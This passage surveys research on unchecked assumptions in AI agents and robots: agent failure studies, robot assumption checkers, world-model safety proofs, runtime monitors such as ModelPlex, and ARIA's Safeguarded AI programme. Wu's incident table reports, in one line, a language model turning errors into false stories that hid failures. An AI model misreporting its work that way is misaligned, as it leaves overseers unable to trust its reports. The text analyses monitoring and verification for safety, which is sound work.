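The pass rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios. One model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. If the second model succeeded, the first made the scenario harder. The final set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

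The study is more informative about why agents fail. Somebody had already stated each condition in the scenario file, and reviewers made sure that an agent could discover it through the actions available to it. The study can therefore show that agents often act without checking such conditions, but not how they would deal with a condition that neither the agents nor the authors had thought of.

### Early assumptions that nobody revisits

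An agent that doesn't check at the start might still notice its mistake later. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and sorted the failures into seven classes.

One of the classes is false assumptions. A database agent assumed that every table had a "created_at" column and kept inventing similar names in its queries. Another agent, which had to change the permissions on everyone's files except the user's own, assumed that certain files belonged to the user without checking who owned them. A robot that had to put a block in a bowl of a different colour assumed it had the usual task and matched the colours. All three agents made these assumptions themselves, but a prompt can also contain a false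 assumption.

Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to three classes combined (false assumptions, limited memory and forgetting earlier instructions), so false assumptions alone account for at most that share. A language model classified the failures, and on a sample of 40 failed runs it agreed well with one human annotator (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61), so the boundaries between classes are not sharp.

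Wang and colleagues' false-assumption class covers only some of the failures caused by unchecked background conditions. Suppose someone renames a column while a database agent is working, and the agent keeps using the old name. Wang and colleagues classify this as an environment failure, because the world changed. An agent that had the wrong column name from the beginning would count as making a false assumption, even though both agents relied on an unchecked condition that didn't hold.

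The explanation in Wang and colleagues for why early assumptions survive has three steps:

1. A long task leads an agent to commit to an assumption early, since it has to start somewhere.
2. Later steps reuse the assumption, so it becomes a premise of everything that follows.
3. The agent takes intermediate results as confirmation instead of as a reason to look at the premise again.

The plan stays internally consistent while it moves further from the facts. This is plausible, and it resembles Hempel's warning about scientists who blame every deviant result on a disturbance. However, this pattern is part of the definition of the class, not an experimental result. Researchers could test it directly by planting a false assumption at different points in a task and measuring how often agents correct it.

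Writing an assumption down doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, either. In the study's examples of forgetting, an agent is told not to modify sensitive system files and later deletes one, even though the instruction is still in the text it can read. For company policies, Gao and colleagues have a program check each action instead of relying on the model's attention. When they removed that program from the trained system, the share of runs that complied with the policy fell from 95% to 90%.

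Some of an agent's assumptions aren't in its language model at all, since the parts of its world model are scattered across prompts, tools and controller code. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents what this led to in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner as messages. Wu examined 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something failed while every automatic indicator reported that all was well:

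| Class of silent failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the operating system or platform | 1 |
| Design assumption that doesn't match reality | 4 |
| Error message lost or stripped of its cause | 5 |
| Language model turns an error into a false story | 4 |
| Skipped deployment step or faulty diagnostic tool | 8 |

In one of the four design-assumption incidents, a component looked for a registry file in three locations, but the deployment process had put it somewhere else. The component then switched to a mode without filtering and ran that way for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. The tests passed throughout because the developers had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption.

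In another of the four, a program read a language model's output by line number. The model sometimes left out a line, which put every later item in the wrong place. The program's designers had assumed a fixed format, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks on its configuration and behaviour, but people reading its messages still discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them in advance, though the checks added after each incident could stop 87% of them from recurring. The engineer's list of conditions for the lift grew in the same way.

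Wu's counts come from a single system and include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped build the assistant, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The four design-assumption incidents are therefore good evidence that such failures occur and can last for days, but poor evidence of how common they are.

### Asking an agent to list its assumptions

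An easy remedy would be to have the agent list its assumptions before it acts. Gao and colleagues' harness nearly does this by requiring the agent to give, with every action, its predicted changes, a plan for verifying them and a list of uncertainties. In the example in the harness's instructions, an agent about to create a user account notes that it can't yet tell which default values the system will add.

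The experiments don't show whether this list of uncertainties helps. The researchers removed the written rules, the record of the current state and the policy program one at a time, but every version of the harness they compared had such a list. The case of the six pieces of equipment gives some reason for doubt. The agent's instructions warned it that a success message doesn't prove that the system has saved every field, and told it to verify important changes, but it finished without reading back any of the costs.

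Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested a different remedy, more reasoning time, by rerunning six models with a larger budget for thinking before each action. The pass rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.4 for GPT-5.2, and fell by 0.5 to 3.4 points for the other four. With 205 scenarios, differences this small could be due to chance. An agent can't learn that a phone is connected to an Apple TV by reasoning alone, and extra thinking didn't reliably lead the models to check. The models weren't asked to list their assumptions, so the results don't show whether a list would have prompted the missing check.

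To test the list itself, a researcher could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the request and compare the safe completion rates. World of Workflows would suit this well because its hidden workflows are documented. The researcher could also count how many of these workflows the agent named as possibilities before its first failure, and how many of those it then checked.

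## Robots that check their designers' assumptions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at Brigham Young University developed a method in which a robot's designers list the assumptions that each of its decision algorithms relies on, then write a program for each assumption that tests it while the robot works. The researchers called the method assumption-alignment tracking, where "alignment" means the fit between the algorithms and the world, not agreement with human values.

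Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, introduced the method with one simulated robot. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, added two more systems, one of them a real robot arm. The method lists a robot's background conditions and monitors them, and the robot uses the results to forecast whether it will finish its task in time. These robots are simple by the standards of 2026, but it is hard to think of a more literal way to track a machine's background conditions.

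### What each algorithm assumes

The first robot has to drive to its charger past walls and other obstacles, guided by a camera that looks down from above. Three algorithms control it, and the designers listed what each assumes about its inputs and outputs:

| Algorithm | Some assumptions about its inputs | Assumed output |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper, which turns camera images into a map | The image has little noise; only the robot is blue and only the charger is red | A consistent and accurate map |
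| Planner, which finds a path | The map is correct; nothing moves except the robot | A path of consistent length |
| Controller, which drives the wheels | The path is feasible; the robot goes straight when told to | Movement as expected |

For this robot, the designers wrote more than 20 assumption checkers, each of which returns true or false at each time step. They also listed the assumption that the camera is in the expected place and points straight down, but didn't write a checker for it because doing so was too difficult. For the arm, they stated an assumption about the camera's calibration but didn't check it either.

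Because designers can miss assumptions, Cao and colleagues also use progress checkers, which measure, for example, the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. Like the two-minute timer at the lift, progress checkers don't need a list of conditions, but they respond late.

### From a score to a forecast

One assumption is that the camera image has little noise. The formulas below come from the 2023 paper, but the numbers are invented. The robot has been driving for 60 seconds and must arrive within 300.

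1. The checker scores the assumption 1 while the image is clean and 0 when it is too noisy.
2. The robot smooths the score, adding 0.3 times the previous smoothed value to 0.7 times the new score. If the noise persists, the value falls from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.09. After a single false alarm, it recovers from 0.3 to 0.79 at the next clean image.
3. The planner estimates the remaining time on the supposition that every assumption holds. It allows four seconds for each segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the driving time at full speed. With ten segments and 50 seconds of driving, that makes 100 seconds.
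4. A model searches records of past runs for the moments whose scores were most like the present ones. Each past moment comes with a ratio, η, of the time the robot then needed to the time its planner had estimated.
5. Each past moment gives a forecast: the elapsed time plus η times the planner's estimate.

The researchers used the 15 nearest moments for this robot, but three are enough to show the calculation. The distance to a past moment is the sum of the differences between its scores and the present ones, and closer moments get more weight.

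| Past moment | Distance | Weight | η | Forecast (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 60 + 200 = 260 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 60 + 260 = 320 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 60 + 300 = 360 |

The predicted arrival is within 300 seconds only for moment A, so the forecast probability of success is 0.2. The designers didn't have to work out how camera noise slows the robot down, because the model estimates that from past runs.

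The scores can also help explain a low forecast of success. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) gives an example from a simulated robot that arranges blocks. At one point the robot's forecast of success was about 0.05, and one violated assumption was labelled "setup grippable". Reversing only that score and recalculating gave a forecast of 0.75. A few steps later, according to the paper, the assumption became true and the actual forecast rose to about 0.75. This kind of explanation would be useful to someone repairing the robot. However, real conditions often change together, so reversing one score while leaving the others unchanged may describe a situation that can't occur. The model had also learned from only 47 runs.

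### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues tested the forecasts on three tasks:

| | Driving to a charger (simulated) | Crossing a grid maze (simulated) | Arranging nine blocks (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for success | 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | A set number of moves and collisions | 300 seconds |
| Training runs | 82, in two mazes | 1,650, with at most one wrong belief about the world | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |
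| Test runs | 82, in two other mazes | 1,500, with two wrong beliefs | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |

In the grid maze, the robot plans using assumptions about the map, its available moves, the rewards and the probability that a move goes in the intended direction. The experimenters made some of these assumptions false. For the robot driving to its charger, they varied the noise and distortion of the camera image and the speed and drift of the wheels.

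In the driving task, the robot took longer when its checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 across the four mazes (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). To test what the checkers add, Cao and colleagues compared forecasts based on assumption scores alone, progress alone, and both. All three eventually distinguished successful runs from failures well, but the two that used assumption scores did so earlier, especially in the driving and block tasks, where the camera captures the whole scene from the start. The robot in the grid maze senses only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before its checkers could detect much.

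Cao and colleagues compared only versions of their own method. They suggest that it generalizes better than two earlier approaches to robot self-assessment, but they didn't run those approaches on the same tasks.

### When conditions change midway

In six further runs, the experimenters changed something while the robot was working:

| Change | What the robot did | Forecast from assumption scores | Forecast from progress |
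|---|---|---|---|
| Charger: camera noise starts at 60 seconds | Failed to arrive in time | Fell at once | Fell slowly |
| Charger: camera noise stops at 60 seconds | Arrived in time | Rose almost at once | Rose slowly |
| Charger: wheel damage at 60 seconds | Drove in circles | Stayed high for a long time | Stayed high for a long time |
| Maze: new walls at move 15 | Often hit a wall after move 29 | Fell for two moves, then recovered until move 36 | Stayed high until about move 28, then fell sharply |
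| Blocks: camera colours and brightness change at 54 seconds | Failed to finish | Fell quickly | Fell quickly |
| Blocks: a person moves each block the arm reaches for, until 60 seconds | Finished in time | Stayed high | Fell within 30 to 40 seconds, then recovered slowly |

Each row is a single run, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. The method worked as intended in the two runs with camera noise. The other failures are more useful for judging what a list of assumptions can do.

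After the wheel damage, the checkers correctly detected violations of the stated condition. The forecast was still wrong because it depended on the past runs being similar enough to the present one. The drift was now −4.5, while the training runs had covered only −2 to 2, and in those milder cases the robot had often still reached its charger.

In the maze, one checker detected the new walls within one move. At that moment another checker, which tests whether the robot is approaching its goal, stopped signalling, so the total number of violations stayed the same and did not reveal the change. The designers had also not written an assumption checker for the robot hitting walls, so the assumption scores did not show when the collisions began, but a progress checker that counted collisions did.

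The checker meant to detect a changing scene malfunctioned when the person moved the blocks, so the assumption scores looked normal. The forecast of success came true only because the person stopped. Only the progress checker detected the problem. Cao and colleagues conclude that a robot needs both assumption checkers and progress checkers, because progress checkers can catch problems that arise when an assumption is missing or its checker is faulty.

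### The cost of writing checkers

The three algorithms that drive the robot to its charger took about 1,100 lines of code, while tracking their assumptions and making the forecasts took more than 2,700. Lines of code are a crude measure, but the researchers also found the tracking more work than the robot's behaviour. They suggest that writing checkers alongside the algorithms could save more work than it adds, as writing tests often does in ordinary programming, but they didn't test this.

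To save effort, Gautam and colleagues tried making forecasts with only the checkers for either the sensors, the wheels, the environment or the algorithms' outputs. Every subset did much better than chance from the start, and all of them did well after a tenth of the allotted time. The sensor checkers gave the best results for the effort they required. One reason is that violations tend to occur together. For example, a noisy camera often made the robot's wheels appear to malfunction.

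This result probably makes dropping checkers look safer than it is. The runs varied only the camera and the wheels. No run included a second red object, so leaving out the checker for the assumption that there is only one couldn't reduce accuracy. An engineer who used such a comparison to shorten her list would drop the conditions that hadn't failed yet.

Some redundancy among the checkers can also help a robot avoid stopping unnecessarily. In one run with the arm, the lighting changed slightly after 20 seconds, and the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table signalled violations, but those for missing and hidden blocks did not. The forecast stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute. A system that stopped at every violation would have interrupted this successful run.

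Listing the assumptions is also difficult. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that designers need to understand the whole system deeply, which they may not if they assemble it from ready-made components, and that identifying every assumption may be infeasible. They propose that common robotics software should come with a list of its assumptions or with checkers already written. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) similarly criticise the method in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, writing that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated agent can be "staggeringly large". In their alternative, which they call complementary, the robot analyses its own model of the decision it faces. This avoids writing a checker for every assumption, but because the analysis starts from the model, it could still miss a condition that the model omits.

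Checkers are easier to justify if the robot also uses them to choose what to do. *AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) describes a program that has several strategies for repeated two-player games and a list of what each strategy assumes about the other player. For example, one strategy cooperates and punishes defection, which assumes that punishment will bring the other player back to cooperating. Checkers score the assumptions, and the program uses the scores to forecast each strategy's payoff and plays the strategy with the highest forecast. Over three 20-round games, it earned more than each of three other algorithms, although this version needed carefully written checkers and extensive training data.

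### Assessing the self-assessment

The wheel damage left the robot confident and wrong. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, therefore added a second model that estimates whether the first model's forecast is correct. It uses four inputs:

- how far the current scores are from the most similar ones in the training data
- how confident the first model is in its prediction
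- the elapsed time as a share of the predicted total time
- the share of the task already completed

Cao and colleagues measured both models' area under the curve (AUC) and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They also tried giving the first model the extra data used to train the second, and tried Platt calibration, a standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities.

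| Model | Charger: AUC | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: AUC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First model with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The paper presents the second model's higher AUC as an improvement over the first, but the two figures measure different things. The first model's AUC measures how well it predicts whether the robot will succeed, while the second's measures how well it predicts whether the first model is right. The second model's AUC of 0.948 therefore means that the robot can usually tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, not that it can predict success that well. Recognizing bad forecasts would help it decide when to ask a person. If the aim is only a more accurate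 probability of success, Platt calibration is simpler and about as well calibrated. Cao and colleagues leave how to combine the two models to future work.

The second model can't remove the need for further checks, because all its inputs come from the existing checkers and from measures of time and progress. If a technician locks the lift while the delivery robot is on its way, and no checker tests for the lock, both models receive the same inputs as they would if the lift were unlocked, so they produce the same outputs.

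The second model may not recognize an unfamiliar case even for a listed condition. The checker for driving straight returns only true or false, so severe drift can get the same score as mild drift, and the distance from the training data would then be small even though the situation is new. The published tests of the second model provide little evidence on this, since they used camera and wheel faults for the charger task and camera faults for the arm. Leaving out the distance input reduced the AUC only from 0.939 to 0.913 in one task and from 0.948 to 0.912 in the other.

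A third model could estimate when the second is wrong, but it would depend on its own training data being representative, as would any model added after it. The second model is still a simple way to catch bad forecasts in conditions like those already recorded, since it needs extra runs but no new assumption checkers.

### Monitoring robots in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to reduce the labour of writing checks. In *iAm.md* (2026), an agent writes executable checks for a robot's skills using a document about the robot's configuration. When a failure exposes an unsupported assumption, the agent revises the checks and keeps them for later requests, so its list grows after failures, as the engineer's does. With the document, the robot completed its first task in 50 minutes and succeeded in 4 of 10 grasps. Without it, the robot hadn't finished after nearly 110 minutes and had failed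 at all 19 grasps. The comparison removed the document rather than the checks, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

Another approach doesn't need a list of assumptions. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot-control model, π0.5, to estimate when it needs help from another model, Astra. The experimenters let π0.5 continue several times from each of 5,055 recorded situations, and used the fraction of attempts that failed as the training target for its need for help. The estimate can reflect conditions that nobody has named, if they affected the recorded attempts. But unlike a failed assumption check, a high estimate doesn't by itself identify what is wrong.

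Both approaches need a reliable way to tell whether the robot has succeeded. In simulated trials, *From Language to Action* (2026) found that robots controlled by language models sometimes believed they had completed a task when they had failed. A progress checker that relied on such a belief would miss the failure.

Researchers have also begun to specify what a monitor requires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording, for each monitored assumption, the signal that tests it, how often that signal updates, the threshold for a violation, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Such a record would have been useful for the faulty checker in the block task. The paper warns that monitors can fail because of gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts. For software agents, *Accountable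 partial understanding* (2026) would attach assumptions to the claims and evidence that rest on them. The aim is to make critical assumptions visible, not to capture every background belief, so someone still has to judge which ones are critical.

Some monitors come with a proof, as in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* by Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026). Their robot patrols an area divided into parts. Its uncertainty about a part falls while it observes that part and rises while it is elsewhere. Calculating safe limits for the whole area is difficult, so the monitor checks each part separately and combines the outcomes. Nenchev and Sotiriadis prove that this gives the same result as checking the whole system, but only under certain independence assumptions, which become background conditions of the monitor.

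## Safety proofs that hold only relative to a stated world model

Nenchev and Sotiriadis proved that their patrol robot's monitor was correct under certain assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees of this kind to be the main evidence that an advanced AI system is safe. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Joseph Halpern, whose causal models appear in the example of the match and the oxygen.

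They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests a low failure rate. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the figure would then no longer apply. The proposal asks for three components instead:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
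- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the world model's terms
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The verifier's result holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possible effects. The verifier can't test whether the model is complete, because it has no information about the world beyond the model.

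### A valid proof about a dry road

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The world model contains the car's position and speed, and a rule that full braking reduces the speed by 8 m/s every second. The specification is that the car stops before the obstacle. The control program brakes fully when the obstacle is 30 m ahead. A proof that it is safe takes four steps:

1. A car with speed v and constant deceleration b stops after v/b seconds.
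2. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b).
3. With v = 20 and b = 8, that is 400/16 = 25 m.
4. Since 25 is less than 30, the car stops with 5 m to spare.

On a wet road the brakes might manage only 4 m/s². The car then needs 400/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop, and after 30 m it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h. An auditor who rechecked the proof line by line would find no mistake, because every step was valid, but one of its premises was false. The model has no variable for rain. Its assumption about the road is built into the braking figure of 8 m/s², much as the equation F = M depended on oxygen without including it.

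Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes safety claims in the form A → [α]P, which means that if A is true at the start, P is true after every run of the model α. His group's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, can prove such claims about systems that combine computer control with physical motion. Platzer warns that the claims are still about α, so renaming the file for a verified bouncing-ball model "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer.

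### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies these levels to the braking car.

| Level | World model | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | A network learned to brake from recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A network predicts the next camera images |
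| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to ones that people have written | The system proposes braking models and gives the textbook one a high probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have read every equation, including the one for tyre grip |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The braking rule comes with a proof from the physics of rubber and asphalt |
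| 5 | None; the specification must be true in every possible world | The program never commands braking and acceleration together |

One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Level 5 avoids assumptions about the road because it guarantees something weaker than stopping in time.

An auditor could see the number 8 from Level 3 upwards. Even Level 4 wouldn't settle whether the number is right today, because the laws of physics don't determine whether it has rained. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which we have to infer from data because we can't deduce them from physics alone.

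A Level 1 model might predict a drive very accurately and still be of little use for a safety argument. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that prediction and assurance have different requirements. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but to judge whether a vehicle is safe, engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility worsens or a sensor degrades, which is a question about interventions. They also need the model to specify its assumptions, the limits of its uncertainty, the behaviour it permits and the conditions under which a safety claim remains valid. Current world models usually do not include these.

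Zou adds that a vehicle's perception system, planner, simulator, run-time monitors and safety case may each be based on different assumptions about the vehicle's operating limits. If the simulator used a braking rate of 8 m/s² and the planner used 6 m/s², an engineer who audited only one of them would be misled about those limits. The article presents an argument but no experiment, and it leaves Zou's own proposal, structural causal world models, to a sequel.

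### Testing the model while the system runs

A car can compare the world model with its own motion. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a test from a model already proved safe. The test checks whether any run of the model leads from one set of sensor readings to the next. If one does, the safety proof covers what just happened. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and a fallback action takes over.

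Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. It contains x litres and holds at most m. At least once every T seconds, a controller chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second. The derivation has three stages:

1. A logical formula says that the model has at least one run from the old readings to the new ones. A computer can't easily evaluate this in real time, because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations.
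2. A theorem prover simplifies the formula in advance, proving whatever is true for all readings.
3. What remains is arithmetic. Write x⁺ for the new amount of water and t for the time since the last decision. The test is that −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T, that x⁺ = x + f × t, that neither amount is negative and that t is between 0 and T.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 99, and T is 2 seconds. The controller may then choose a flow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5, the tank should be exactly full after 2 seconds. A reading of 99.6 would fail the second condition, perhaps because of a leak or a sticking valve. In practice the test needs some slack, because the model ignores details such as disturbances in the pipes.

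Watching for an overflow would detect the harm only after it had happened, so Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect, and a model monitor checks afterwards whether the world responded as the model predicts. A prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the world departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

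Unlike hand-written assumption checkers, the model monitor doesn't need a list of things that could go wrong. When the car brakes, its speed should fall by 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. On the wet road it falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the car fails the test, as it would on gravel, with worn brakes or for a cause no designer had thought of. Platzer reports a similar result for his bouncing ball. To simplify the notation, he had assumed the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The proof is correct, but a real ball fails the test because it does lose speed.

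However, the alarm on the wet road comes too late. Until the car brakes, it moves at a steady 20 m/s, and models of a dry road and a wet road predict the same motion, so every test passes. When the first test fails, the obstacle is 28 m away and the car needs another 48 m to stop. The only fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. Braking gently beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the car can decelerate at 2 m/s² on both surfaces. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors observe only in part, says that a violation would be "recoverable in the model" if the fallback stepped in at its start, but on this road the fallback can't stop the car in time.

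The prediction monitor could prevent the crash if its designer had allowed for braking as weak as 4 m/s². The monitor decides every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 m, so it would start braking between 52 m and 50 m from the obstacle. But that bound on braking is another assumption, and ice would violate it. Mitsch and Platzer say that guarantees are impossible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit. Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations when they take readings, but the fallback cannot guarantee safety.

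The test also covers only what the model represents. If the model contains one obstacle and a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, the car's motion fits the model until the collision. A distance sensor that always reads 10 m too far would also pass the test, because the change between two readings would still be correct.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the method with a set of safety rules for self-driving cars. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues generate control programs together with proofs that the executable code is faithful to the verified model, and they tried the result on ordinary robotics hardware. They say the remaining question is whether the physical environment is faithful to the model, which their monitors check at run time. The proofs rule out many programming errors, but they don't ensure that a car on a wet road will stop within the distance the model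 assumes.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, while the dangers people most want to rule out involve human bodies, societies and machines that wear out. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that the design was free of certain errors, but it did not show that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail on the way.

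Biology is even harder to model. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that screens genetic sequences and keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. A 2022 University of Illinois simulation of a very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life.

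Social effects raise the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that many facts about the world can affect whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

They respond first that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can specify a set of ways a person might behave instead of predicting one, and the verifier must then prove the system safe for all of them. Similarly, the car's designer could prove that the car stops in time for any deceleration of at least 4 m/s² if it starts braking 50 m away. That proof would still hold in the rain.

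A more cautious world model can force a car to drive more slowly. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's lane and the model allows any movement at up to 3 m/s. She could be in the lane in 0.67 seconds, and even on a dry road the car can stop that quickly only from about 19 km/h. To be sure of stopping first, it would have to slow to that speed whenever someone stood that close on the pavement. A lower limit on pedestrian speed would let the car drive faster but would exclude a child who runs. Someone therefore has to justify which behaviours the model leaves out.

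Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to discount a guarantee when the model may be wrong. If the probability of a model error is at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6% for an hour. With ε of one in 1,000, it is below 3%. The proof doesn't supply ε. The car's designer could estimate it from weather records, but she has no records for causes she hasn't thought of. Hempel doubted that any theory supplies its own figures for disturbances.

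Another reply, though not fully convincing, is that a dangerous AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Such a system needs to predict the course of its chosen plan, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every action the system might take. The system's own model might also consist of network weights that nobody can read, which would put it at Level 1.

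The proponents' best reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who sees "b = 8" can dispute it, whereas a network trained on dry roads contains no such line. But a written model states only some of the assumptions it depends on, which is the qualification problem again. The designer who wrote "b = 8" may never have considered rain, and if she adds "on a dry road", she still hasn't mentioned oil, leaves or worn tyres.

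The dispute is narrower for restricted tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesizer refuses a fixed list of sequences requires a model of the machine, but proving that it refuses anything harmful requires a model of human biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but denies that this can substitute for work on AI safety.

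For systems in open surroundings, the proposal adds run-time monitors and a simpler backup system. Switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. Its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and might assume braking of only 2 m/s². This is an improvement if the monitor acts early enough, but a backup that starts 30 m from the obstacle can't compensate for the longer stopping distance on a wet road.

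### A workflow verified under an assumption

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, apply the same division of labour to language-model agents. They use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to verify workflows, which are written plans of the steps an agent should take. Their system works in three layers:

1. It checks the workflow's structure. It can detect, for example, that a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.
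2. It gives each step conditions that must be true before it and conditions that should be true afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs, such as a particular field in a data file.
3. After a run, it checks whether the conditions were in fact true.

The proof in the second layer assumes that if a step's preconditions are true, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions are also true. This assumption, called LLMExec, plays the same role as "b = 8" does for the car. It is at least written down, and the third layer tests it on each run, as ModelPlex tests a physical model.

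The quality of that test varies by condition. Lean can evaluate a condition with an exact definition, such as whether a file has the required format. An ordinary Python program checks conditions that Lean can't evaluate, such as whether a web address responds. If a condition exists only in plain English, another language model judges it, and that model can make the same mistakes as the agent. A language model also writes the conditions from the instructions for each step. If it leaves one out, the workflow can pass without that condition being checked.

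Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed verification with workflows that failed it, using five language models, 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. The verified workflows did 14.8% better on average in programming and 9.07% better on the questions. A carefully written workflow is more likely both to pass and to work, so the comparison doesn't show that the missing conditions caused the difference. Revising verified workflows after failed runs improved the programming results by a further 7.47%, but the agent retried the same problem, so part of that gain may come from the second attempt.

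### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this agenda since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

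In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop machine learning for this purpose. The programme's leaders had come to expect many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that they would select no team.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme and published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. An undated announcement on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects,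 sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices.

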